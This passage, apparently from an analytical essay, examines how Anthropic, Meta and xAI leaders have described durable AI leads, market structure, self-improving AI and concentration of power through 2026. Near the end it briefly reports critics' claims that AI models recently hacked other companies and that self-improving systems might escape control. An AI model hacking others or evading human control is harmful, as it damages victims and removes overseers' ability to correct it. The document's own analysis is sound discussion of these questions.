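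A cycle here means the training of one generation of models. Anthropic told investors that its next big model would cost about $1 billion over 18 months, and that models of this kind could begin to automate large parts of the economy. Unlike Altman's remark about the light cone, Anthropic's forecast had a date, so investors could eventually check it.

### Too far ahead for whom?

The published sentences contain no explanation of why nobody could catch up, but the cost of training might be enough to prevent it. Suppose each generation costs ten times as much to train as the one before. A company with the best $1 billion model can sell it and spend the income on a $10 billion model. A newcomer has to raise the $10 billion from investors who have never seen it sell anything, and one generation later it needs $100 billion.

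Recursive self-improvement could also extend the lead, since models that can automate large parts of the economy can probably automate some AI research. Automated research might help one rich lab pull away from the others, whereas high costs only protect rich labs from newcomers.

People have argued ever since about whom Anthropic meant by "anyone". Some think the company meant newcomers. If two companies have the best models and a third spends $10 billion to join them, the two leaders can cut their prices or release improvements they were holding back, which leaves the newcomer with the third-best model and few customers. Other companies expect this, so they don't try. Intel and AMD shared the market for PC processors in roughly this way for decades. On this reading, Anthropic could have kept pace with OpenAI without ever planning to pass it.

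Others think "anyone" plainly included OpenAI, since the deck was about competing with OpenAI and investors were unlikely to pay billions for a permanent second place. The wording supports a reading between these two. Anthropic used the plural "companies", so it expected a leading group. It also implied that any company outside that group by 2026 would stay outside, and in 2023 nobody could be sure OpenAI would be in it.

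The argument became heated because some critics believed Amodei had assured early supporters that Anthropic would not try to get meaningfully ahead. If he had, they said, he must have misled either those supporters or his investors. Defenders replied that a lab can be far ahead without releasing its best model, and that start-ups routinely oversell themselves. Outsiders can't settle this because it depends on what was said in private conversations.

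VentureBeat linked the fundraising plan to a worry about "industrial capture", in which a handful of people and companies control most of the resources that AI needs. If Anthropic's forecast is true, that control would become permanent.

### From companies to countries

Amodei's best-known public writing about a lasting lead concerns countries. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about what powerful AI could do for health and poverty, but it also proposes an "entente strategy". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries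 might find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He didn't base this hope on AI improving itself. In a footnote, he wrote that powerful AI would probably help build more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because factors other than intelligence would limit what AI could do.

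Three months later, Amodei gave self-improvement a larger role in his argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released cheap models that came close to American ones, and many commentators took this as proof that US limits on chip exports had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that the limits now mattered more. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year, so a model that cost $100 million would cost about $25 million a year later. He thought DeepSeek had roughly matched US models that were seven to ten months old. But he argued that companies respond to lower costs by spending the same amount or more on a smarter model, so the lab with the most chips still ends up ahead.

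Dario Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would "definitely" have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be bipolar, and China might take a commanding lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China didn't have the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models for a time. Because AI can help make smarter AI, he wrote, there was at least a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

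DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought a country could hide purchases of that size but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth. His case for a lasting national lead therefore depends on governments being able to deny chips to a rival country. No American lab can do that to another, so his argument is little help in predicting which company will win.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that tighter export controls, together with action against distillation, might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". According to the paper, more computing power lets a lab run more experiments and find better methods, and this cycle speeds up as AI does more of the research, so that an advantage in chips grows into a durable lead in AI. The paper projected that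 Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

In the same paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest in which the leader has more say over the rules. This is a weaker claim than the one in the 2023 pitch, although Anthropic also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI.

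Even by Amodei's account, it is unclear whether a two-year lead would be enough. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's proposed lead is at least a year shorter than that gap.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against the interests of US national security. He argued that if the West tried to win, China would try too, and both would cut corners. Since nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, he said, whoever built it first would lose along with everyone else. Anthropic answers that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful, whereas a close contest makes labs rush. But American labs racing each other have the same reason to rush, and a two-year lead over China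 would do nothing to slow them.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limits on chips and distillation, because they would weaken the Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei has reason to care about Chinese surveillance regardless of sales. But Altman, whose company faces the same competitors, has played down distillation.

### Three, maybe four

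In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on how AI companies would make money. According to the podcast's transcript, Amodei said he didn't think the field would be a monopoly, and joked that his lawyers never wanted him to use the word. He expected "three, maybe four" companies, as in cloud computing.

Amodei explained that companies such as Facebook become monopolies through network effects, because people join the service their friends already use. He said AI has little in the way of network effects. Cloud computing has few suppliers because entering the business takes enormous capital and rare skill. A newcomer with $100 billion would also be betting that it could learn everything the existing suppliers know, and its success would drive down the profits that had attracted it. He expected AI companies to do somewhat better than cloud companies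 because models differ more than cloud services do. For example, one model may suit a certain kind of programming, and another may have a style that customers prefer.

He had in mind a model named after the nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all the firms' output. Profits shrink as more firms enter, but they don't disappear. In the usual textbook version, with identical firms and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, three firms together earn 75 percent of what a monopolist would, or 25 percent each. Four firms together earn 64 percent, or 16 percent each.

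The labs would do much worse under a different textbook model, in which firms sell identical products, compete on price and can each serve the whole market. Two such firms are enough to push the price down to cost. Cournot's model fits AI better at present, because labs reserve data centres a year or two ahead and can't serve more customers than their chips allow. It would fit less well if the industry built too many chips.

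Amodei also had to explain why the labs were losing money if the market was so favourable, and he gave an invented example. A model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves $2 billion. But in that year the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $8 billion overall. He expected profits once training budgets stopped growing so fast. Patel objected that a lab that stopped training would have perhaps two months of profit before its model fell behind. Patel seems right that profits depend on staying close to the leaders, though that is also true of Intel and many drug companies.

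Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power if it expected what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Amodei answered that if he committed to buying $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Patel replied that a competitor might spend the trillion. Amodei agreed that the competitor would gain something, but said that each extra dollar spent on training yields less improvement than the one before, and that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

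Amodei was willing to be somewhat behind in computing power rather than risk the company, which suggests that he expected second or third place to be worth a great deal. A chief executive who thought the first company to reach powerful AI would take everything would find that gamble much harder to refuse. Amodei still found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

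He raised one objection to his own forecast. If AI models learn to produce new models on their own, that ability could spread through the economy until anyone can build anything and no business has a "moat", or protection against competitors. He said this would commoditize the whole economy at once, including AI. He placed this stage well after powerful AI arrives, said he didn't know what would happen then, and wondered whether people might even want it.

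### What changed after the pitch

In the interview, Amodei still argues, as in the 2023 pitch, that high costs keep newcomers out. If the pitch was only about newcomers, he has hardly changed his mind. But he no longer says that the leaders will stay out of reach for good. His view of AI that builds AI has also changed. In the pitch, this ability seemed likely to put the owners of the best models further ahead, but in the last stage he described to Patel, it wipes out everyone's advantage.

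Anthropic's position had also changed. In 2023 it was a small company that needed billions of dollars soon, and predicting a deadline after which nobody could catch up gave investors a reason to hurry. By 2026 it was one of the three or four leading AI companies. A company in that position, with lawyers worried about antitrust cases, has good reason to predict a stable market with several sellers. Each forecast suited Anthropic when its leaders made it, so neither is strong evidence of what they privately believed.

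There is also a tension with what Amodei says about countries. In January 2026, a month before the interview, he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* of a "runaway advantage", in which a loop of recursive self-improvement might let the current leader increase its lead and become difficult to catch. He concluded that no authoritarian country should be allowed to reach this loop first, but he didn't ask what it would do for the leading company.

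Access to chips can explain some of the difference. American labs can all buy them, so a lab that falls behind can still run its own research loop, whereas a country under export controls may not be able to. Timing could explain more of it, if the lead grows for a while before the knowledge spreads. The outcome would then depend on how long the lead keeps growing. If one lab pulled away from the others for two years, it might not matter to them that its methods became widely known in the third.

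### Power "almost by accident"

Amodei has been more willing than most lab heads to call his own industry a danger. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, followed by democratic governments with strong AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. Amodei admitted that it was awkward to include AI companies as the head of one. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they control the data centres, know best how to use the models and in some cases speak every day to tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. Amodei suggested that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda or let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

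Patel asked whether a balance of power between AI systems might keep everyone safe. Amodei doubted that three or four companies with similar models would check one another, because one person or model might be able to do damage that all the others together could not prevent. Brockman had argued the opposite to Musk in 2016, saying that many agents of roughly equal ability could restrain a bad one. If Amodei is right, competition between four sellers keeps prices down without protecting the public from an abuse of power.

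In the essay, Amodei also treats wealth as a source of power. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of the US economy, which would be $600 billion today. Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei could imagine AI companies, chipmakers and the businesses that build on them taking in $3 trillion a year and being worth $30 trillion, with personal fortunes in the trillions. Such fortunes would not require a single winner. If three companies were worth $10 trillion each, anyone who owned a tenth of one would have $1 trillion. He feared that a few people could then control government policy, while ordinary citizens lost their influence because the economy no longer needed their work.

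In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Nikhil Kamath, an Indian entrepreneur and podcaster, that he was "somewhat uncomfortable" with how power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). "By accident" is a generous description, because Anthropic had told investors in 2023 that a few companies would soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch, and had asked for $5 billion to be one of them.

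Critics have accused Amodei of wanting power for himself. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is reportedly among those who believe that Amodei thinks only Anthropic can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and denied ever saying anything like it, according to Fortune (2025). He doesn't make that claim in any of his essays. He argues in them for a lead for democracies, whose companies include all of Anthropic's main American rivals.

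In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the East India Company and the American industrialists of the Gilded Age had captured the state or taken on some of its functions. He worried that AI would soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wanted checks on both. For companies, he proposed compulsory outside testing, modelled on US aircraft certification, and a government power to block dangerous models. One of the four things to test for is automated research that could make other dangers arrive faster, which is also the ability most likely to give a lab a runaway lead. But the government could block only the deployment of such models, so a lab could still use them internally, as it could under Hassabis's plan.

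### Asking rivals to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman publicly supported slowing AI development. Like Hassabis's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, their support makes sense only if the leaders think rivals are close behind.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

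Another invented example, using figures Amodei gave Patel, helps show why customers might be suspicious. A lab pays $100 billion a year for computing power, uses half of it for training and takes in $150 billion from customers, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If that lab alone stopped training, its customers would soon leave for better models. But if every lab stopped together, customers would have nowhere better to go. Each lab would save $50 billion and double its profit, while subscribers paid the same fee for models that no longer improved.

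A pause can be good for both safety and the companies' profits, and an outsider can't tell from the pause alone which motivated it. Still, two executives can publicly support the same policy without having agreed on anything, and the subscribers would have to show that an agreement existed. Amodei also disclosed the idea to the government by requesting a waiver, which would be unusual for a cartel. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what labs may discuss.

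### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. The filing sets out who would control the company if it did get far ahead. Fortune reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic's shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share held by their own company. They can give away 80 percent of their wealth, as each has pledged to do, without losing that vote.

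Public shareholders therefore have almost no say, and can neither force Anthropic to race for profit nor stop it from racing. The design addresses one fear in Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 email to Musk, since no single founder has control, and the founders' vote lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. But the trust's powers can be amended. Amodei wrote in June that AI companies need more separation of powers than other businesses have. Anthropic has more than most, but all of it comes from rules the company wrote itself.

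Many people outside the company were not reassured. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central charge, according to The Next Web, was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The signatories included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

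How reasonable that decision was depends on which of Amodei's forecasts one accepts. A lab that paused would lose some sales if three or four companies shared the market, but perhaps all its influence if the leader's advantage grew until nobody could close it. Amodei described both futures within about a month, and only the second gives Anthropic a strong reason not to promise to stop alone. Six days after the critics' statement, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back.

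## How did Meta move from giving models away to pursuing superintelligence?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a rival that gives away an equally good model threatens their income. Meta, by contrast, earns nearly all its money from advertising. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that publishing its Llama models was good for both the company and the world. By 2026 Meta had a lab named after superintelligence, was spending more than three times as much on data centres and equipment as in 2024, and was publishing only some of its models.

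### What a free model did for Meta

In April 2024, when Meta released the first Llama 3 models, Patel asked Zuckerberg whether he would publish even a model that had cost $10 billion to develop. Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah" (interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*).

Mark Zuckerberg expected giving Llama away to help Meta partly by lowering its costs. Meta had earlier published its server and data centre designs. Other companies adopted them, suppliers produced the parts in larger volumes, and by his account the lower prices saved Meta billions. He thought Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, and that it would save $10 billion if outside developers found ways to run Llama 10 percent more cheaply.

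He also didn't want to depend on another company's platform. Apple and Google control the software Meta's phone apps run on, and he complained that they took a share of Meta's revenue and that Apple had blocked features Meta wanted to launch. He feared that a handful of labs with closed models would gain the same power over AI products. Meta could protect itself from this by building its own model, even without publishing it. Publishing it let other developers avoid the closed labs too, and encouraged them to build their tools around Llama.

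In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued for giving models away in an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed lab's. He expected Llama to follow Linux, the free operating system that displaced many closed versions of Unix.

He presented this as freedom for developers, but it would also hurt Meta's rivals. Suppose a rival charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $2 to process. If Meta publishes an equally good model, a cloud company with the same costs can run it and charge $2.50. The rival has to come close to that price, and its profit falls from $8 to about 50 cents. Meta had no sales to lose, while the rival has less money for its next model or for products that compete with Instagram. Meta did want a share of the revenue when large cloud companies such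 as Microsoft and Amazon resold Llama.

The argument works only if Meta isn't far ahead. Zuckerberg told Patel that because other competitive models were available, Meta was not "giving away some kind of crazy advantage". He also made an exception for a model that became "more of the product itself", because publishing it would mean "commoditizing yourself". He didn't think AI had reached that point, but he hadn't committed to publishing everything.

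Some investors were unconvinced. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion that year, and quoted Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, who called the benefit to Meta "the big puzzle". The spending is less puzzling than it looks, because Meta also used its chips to choose which posts and videos to show people and would have bought many of the chips anyway.

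### Against the "one true AI"

In June 2024 Zuckerberg criticised people in the industry who talked about building "this one true AI". According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI*, he said it was almost as if they thought they were "creating God or something", and that he didn't think AI would develop that way. ITPro's *‘I find it a pretty big turnoff’* read this as criticism of closed labs, but noted that experts doubted whether Llama itself was fully open source.

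He had given Patel his reasons two months earlier. He didn't think AGI was "one thing", because developers would add abilities such as reasoning, memory and emotional understanding one by one. He thought shortages of energy and other physical limits made an overnight jump to extreme intelligence unlikely. He also expected businesses to want their own AIs, because a shop wouldn't want to reach its customers through an assistant that also sells a competitor's goods.

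Still, Zuckerberg worried about what would happen if one institution got far ahead. He compared it to knowing about security holes a year or two before everyone else, which would let someone break into almost any system. He proposed giving strong AI to everyone so that defenders could also find and fix the holes. Patel asked whether biological weapons worked the same way, and Zuckerberg said he didn't know. Wide access makes people safer where defence is easier than attack, which may not hold for biological weapons because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

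Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea of a single decisive AGI more firmly. In March 2024 he told Lex Fridman that human-level AI would arrive gradually rather than as a single event, because AI still lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, real reasoning and the ability to plan. He blamed Hollywood for the idea that somebody would discover the secret, switch on a machine and have AGI.

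LeCun didn't believe language models would acquire these abilities by reading more text. He estimated that a large model trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, while a four-year-old had taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. If he was right, AGI would need several new ideas, and a company that had one of them would still need the others. Labs that published their research would also spread those ideas. He thought regulation might still leave a few companies in control. In October 2023 he had told Max Tegmark that campaigns about AI's dangers could lead to such rules.

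LeCun's claim that AGI won't arrive on a particular day could be right even if he is wrong about language models. Altman's later remark that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" fits that claim, though he leads a company built on language models. But gradual progress doesn't guarantee that AGI will have several owners, because one company could be first at every step.

### The new lab

Zuckerberg thought Meta had to keep up with competitors on AGI, though he didn't need it to be the only company with AGI. He told Patel that Meta had at first doubted whether its social products needed full AGI, but then found that even a customer-service assistant had to reason. If a competitor solved reasoning while Meta offered a basic chatbot, he said, Meta's product would be "lame".

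Llama 4, released in April 2025, convinced Mark Zuckerberg that Meta was falling behind. That September he told the journalist Alex Heath that he had started a new lab because Meta wasn't on course to be at the frontier, according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. In June Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead the effort, in a deal that Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* values at $14 billion. *Here's How Meta's AI Superintelligence Effort Is Different* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with some offers above $200 million.

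Offers of that size can make sense even if there is no single winner, though they look like a bet on one. Zuckerberg wanted a small team with more computing power per researcher than any other lab. Suppose 100 researchers share $30 billion of computing a year, or $300 million each. A recruit who costs $50 million a year is worth hiring if they make that computing about 17 percent more productive.

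In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would bring it to everyone, for individuals to direct towards their own goals. He contrasted this with the plan of unnamed others in the industry, who wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". The plan he attributed to them resembles what Altman had proposed in 2021 more than what Altman was saying by 2025. Zuckerberg thought the technology's path would probably be settled during the rest of the decade.

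But he also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, suggested that Meta might be preparing to publish less. Safety may well have been a sincere reason, since in 2024 Zuckerberg had reserved the right to withhold dangerous models. The letter also described a commercial reason, though he didn't call it one. A personal superintelligence that knows its user is a product, so the exception he had given Patel would apply to it.

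The letter opens with "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Zuckerberg told Heath that one example was an agent based on Llama 4 that improved parts of Facebook's algorithm. It made changes that would earn a mid-level engineer a promotion, though they were a small share of all improvements. This automation is useful, but it isn't recursive self-improvement, because improving Facebook's feed doesn't improve Llama.

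LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company. By then Meta's main AI effort was to build superintelligence with the kind of model he thought would never reach human level.

### Misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars

In the same September interview, Zuckerberg said that AI might well be a bubble. Railways and fibre-optic cables had proved extremely valuable, he said, but many of the companies that built them took on too much debt and went out of business. Yet he thought building too slowly was the greater risk for Meta. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be "out of position" on what he thought would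 be the most important technology in history.

He gave no probabilities, so the numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose that building for a three-year schedule wastes $200 billion if superintelligence takes longer or never comes, and nothing if it arrives in three years. Suppose also that the industry would make $10 trillion in profit over time from an early arrival, and that Meta would be one of five equally good labs if it was ready.

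If the winner takes all, Meta has a one-in-five chance of $10 trillion if it is ready, worth $2 trillion on average, and gets nothing if it is late. With a 20 percent chance that superintelligence arrives early, building fast gains $400 billion on average (20 percent of $2 trillion) and wastes $160 billion (80 percent of $200 billion), for an average net gain of $240 billion.

If the labs share the market instead, Meta still earns $2 trillion if it is ready, but it gets 15 percent of the profits, or $1.5 trillion, even if it is late. Being late then costs only $500 billion. Building fast gains $100 billion on average and still wastes $160 billion, so Meta would do better to wait.

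| Assumption | Cost of being late | Waste if superintelligence isn't early | Average result of building fast, at a 20% chance of early arrival | Chance of early arrival needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | $2 trillion | $200 billion | +$240 billion | 9% |
| Latecomer earns 15% | $500 billion | $200 billion | −$60 billion | 29% |
| Latecomer earns 15%, and Meta can use half the surplus | $500 billion | $100 billion | +$20 billion | 17% |

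The last row matters because Zuckerberg expected to find a use for spare capacity. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he argued for building early to prepare for "the most optimistic cases". He said some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. If it took longer, he said, Meta could use the extra computing power in its existing business, and at worst it could slow construction until it needed what it had already built. Pichai made a similar argument at Google. But chips bought two years early lose value faster than buildings and power connections, because better chips soon become available.

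His point about past bubbles also gives a company a reason to wait. He noted that when the builders fail, others can buy their assets cheaply. If superintelligence came late, a company that had saved its cash might buy data centres at a discount.

The risk of overspending also differs between labs. Zuckerberg pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep raising money, whereas Meta's survival didn't depend on AI. A $200 billion mistake that Meta could survive might bankrupt a smaller company, which is why Amodei was more cautious about buying computing power. Meta's shareholders were still unhappy, and its shares plunged after the October call, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). But Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

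Zuckerberg kept raising Meta's capital spending. PPC Land reported in October 2025 that Meta expected to spend $70 billion to $72 billion that year, and Meta (2026) forecast $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026. PPC Land later reported that Meta spent $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and had $784 million of free cash flow left. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that third-quarter revenue rose 26 percent to $64.6 billion while capital spending nearly doubled. At the 2026 rate, "a couple hundred billion dollars" is about a year and a half of spending.

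### Open, closed and promised

The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta kept it closed, but on 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model that was distilled from Muse Spark and can run on a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, wrote that the release was due in the "coming weeks".

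Publishing again fits Meta's reasoning in 2024, since the company was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic and had little lead to give away. Publishing will be harder to justify commercially if Meta gets ahead. Zuckerberg told Heath that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models", but promised to publish only "some" models.

In September Meta launched a personal agent, also called Muse, which works on its user's goals around the clock. Meta offers it only as a service, not as a download. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that Zuckerberg planned to give people about 100 million tokens a week free, charge heavy users a subscription and eventually take a small cut of transactions. Meta now has a product to sell whose quality depends directly on its models, so it has more reason to keep the best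 ones to itself than when Llama only supported its advertising business.

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in July that having a state-of-the-art model is very important, but "having that alone doesn't mean you win" (quoted in Kantrowitz, 2026, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*). He expected most of the value to come from how companies use models in products. Meta has reason to hope he is right, because billions of people already use its apps.

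### Who gets superintelligence?

By the summer of 2026, Zuckerberg took it for granted that superintelligence would exist and asked who would have access to it, in an op-ed covered in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He gave his full answer on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one business had superintelligence, he wrote, it would outcompete all others. He also argued that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

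So he accepts that a sole owner would win nearly everything, and he wants to prevent anyone from becoming that owner. He said the "most dangerous scenario" was one in which leading labs trained powerful models and kept them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sounded. This is the opposite of the view that a careful lab should hold back a dangerous model.

PPC Land points out that his examples omit the case where everyone has access but some have much more than others. That case is the most likely one under Meta's plan, which includes free versions for billions of people and an auction of extra computing power. In a lawsuit, a corporation that could afford 1,000 times as much computing power as its opponent would presumably still have the better lawyer. Meta would also own the data centres running most people's agents.

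Zuckerberg wrote that rival labs copy each other's innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because people want the most advanced model. This is a good reason for labs to spend heavily, but it does little to show that one of them will win permanently.

He made an exception for recursive self-improvement. In 2024 he had told Patel that a runaway was not particularly likely. Now he wrote that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and that a system running on a fraction of the world's computing power could then outweigh everyone else combined. With that gain, a lab with 2 percent of the world's computing power would have the equivalent of about twice as much as all the others together.

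He therefore thought that any lab that refused to devote substantial computing power to self-improvement would fall behind. He proposed that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while people directed the "significant majority" of all intelligence.

Giving people most of the chips would not guarantee that they keep most of the effective computing power. If labs give 20 percent of computing power to self-improving systems and 80 percent to people, and only the self-improving systems become a hundred times more efficient, their 20 units become equivalent to 2,000, while people still have 80. People keep their majority only if the new methods quickly reach the systems they use. Zuckerberg suggested that several labs might achieve self-improvement at about the same time and check one another, but he gave no reason to expect this.

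Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, doubted that anyone could control such systems. He noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported both replies in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

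Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should alone decide how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Heath called this a meaningful check but pointed out that Zuckerberg's special shares let him effectively decide who sits on the board. Like the tests Hassabis proposed, the directors' new power covers only releases, not the unreleased models that worried Zuckerberg.

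## What has Elon Musk said since founding xAI about who will win?

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Earlier that month he had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada. He officially launched it in July, less than six months after asking for the pause (Fortune, 2023). The pause would barely have slowed xAI, because it had no model yet and could have spent the six months building one weaker than GPT-4.

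### A third option

That April, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he was "starting late" but would "try to create a third option", according to TechCentral. The other two were Google with DeepMind and OpenAI with Microsoft. He accused Google's Larry Page of not taking safety seriously and complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-seeking ally of Microsoft. In May he told CNBC that Microsoft might be "more in control than, say, the leadership team at OpenAI realizes", according to Fortune (2023). He also wanted the government to regulate AI more strongly than it regulates his car and rocket companies, according to IET, a British engineering institution.

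Musk argued that his own AI would be safer because it would try to understand the universe. According to The Decoder (2023), he said it would find humanity an interesting part of the universe and leave it alive, just as people could exterminate chimpanzees but don't. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since people have destroyed much of the chimpanzees' habitat and kept some in laboratories.

A third lab can act as a counterweight only if several labs can hold power at the same time. If the first AGI takes all, the third lab is only another contender. Somebody who believes this may still want to enter the race, to make it less likely that a careless lab wins. Suppose a founder thinks either of two existing labs would have a 50 percent chance of misusing AGI or losing control of it, and that his own lab would have a 10 percent chance. If he enters and has a 20 percent chance of winning,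 the overall risk falls from 50 percent to 42 percent by his estimate. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds ten percentage points to the risk at every lab, the overall risk rises to 52 percent.

The calculation also depends on the founder's opinion of himself. In 2017, two of Musk's co-founders at OpenAI feared that he might become the dictator.

In February 2025 a group led by xAI formally offered to take over OpenAI. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, later testified that a bid by for-profit investors for a nonprofit seemed to contradict the spirit of Musk's lawsuit, Hairsine reported for Deutsche Welle. The bid also fits badly with the idea of a third option, because it would have put xAI and OpenAI, two of the three, under one owner.

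### Who he expected to win

Musk has usually predicted that xAI would soon be first. In July 2024, when xAI began training on its new Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, he posted that it would help the company produce the world's most powerful AI by December. Grok 3, the model trained there, came out the following February.

In August 2025 Musk posted that xAI would soon be far ahead of every company except Google, and would then pass Google too. He thought Google was most likely to lead for the time being, because it had the most computing power and data. He expected Chinese companies to be the toughest competitors, because China has much more electricity and is very good at building hardware. In January 2026 he told the podcaster Peter Diamandis that on current trends China would have far more AI computing power than the rest of the world.

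These forecasts about who will lead don't imply that the runners-up will get nothing, and at least one of Musk's posts implies several winners. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that Tesla's AI work was only about self-driving cars. OpenAI's lawyer then asked him about his recent post that Tesla would be "one of the companies" to reach AGI, according to *On the stand, Elon Musk can't escape his own tweets*.

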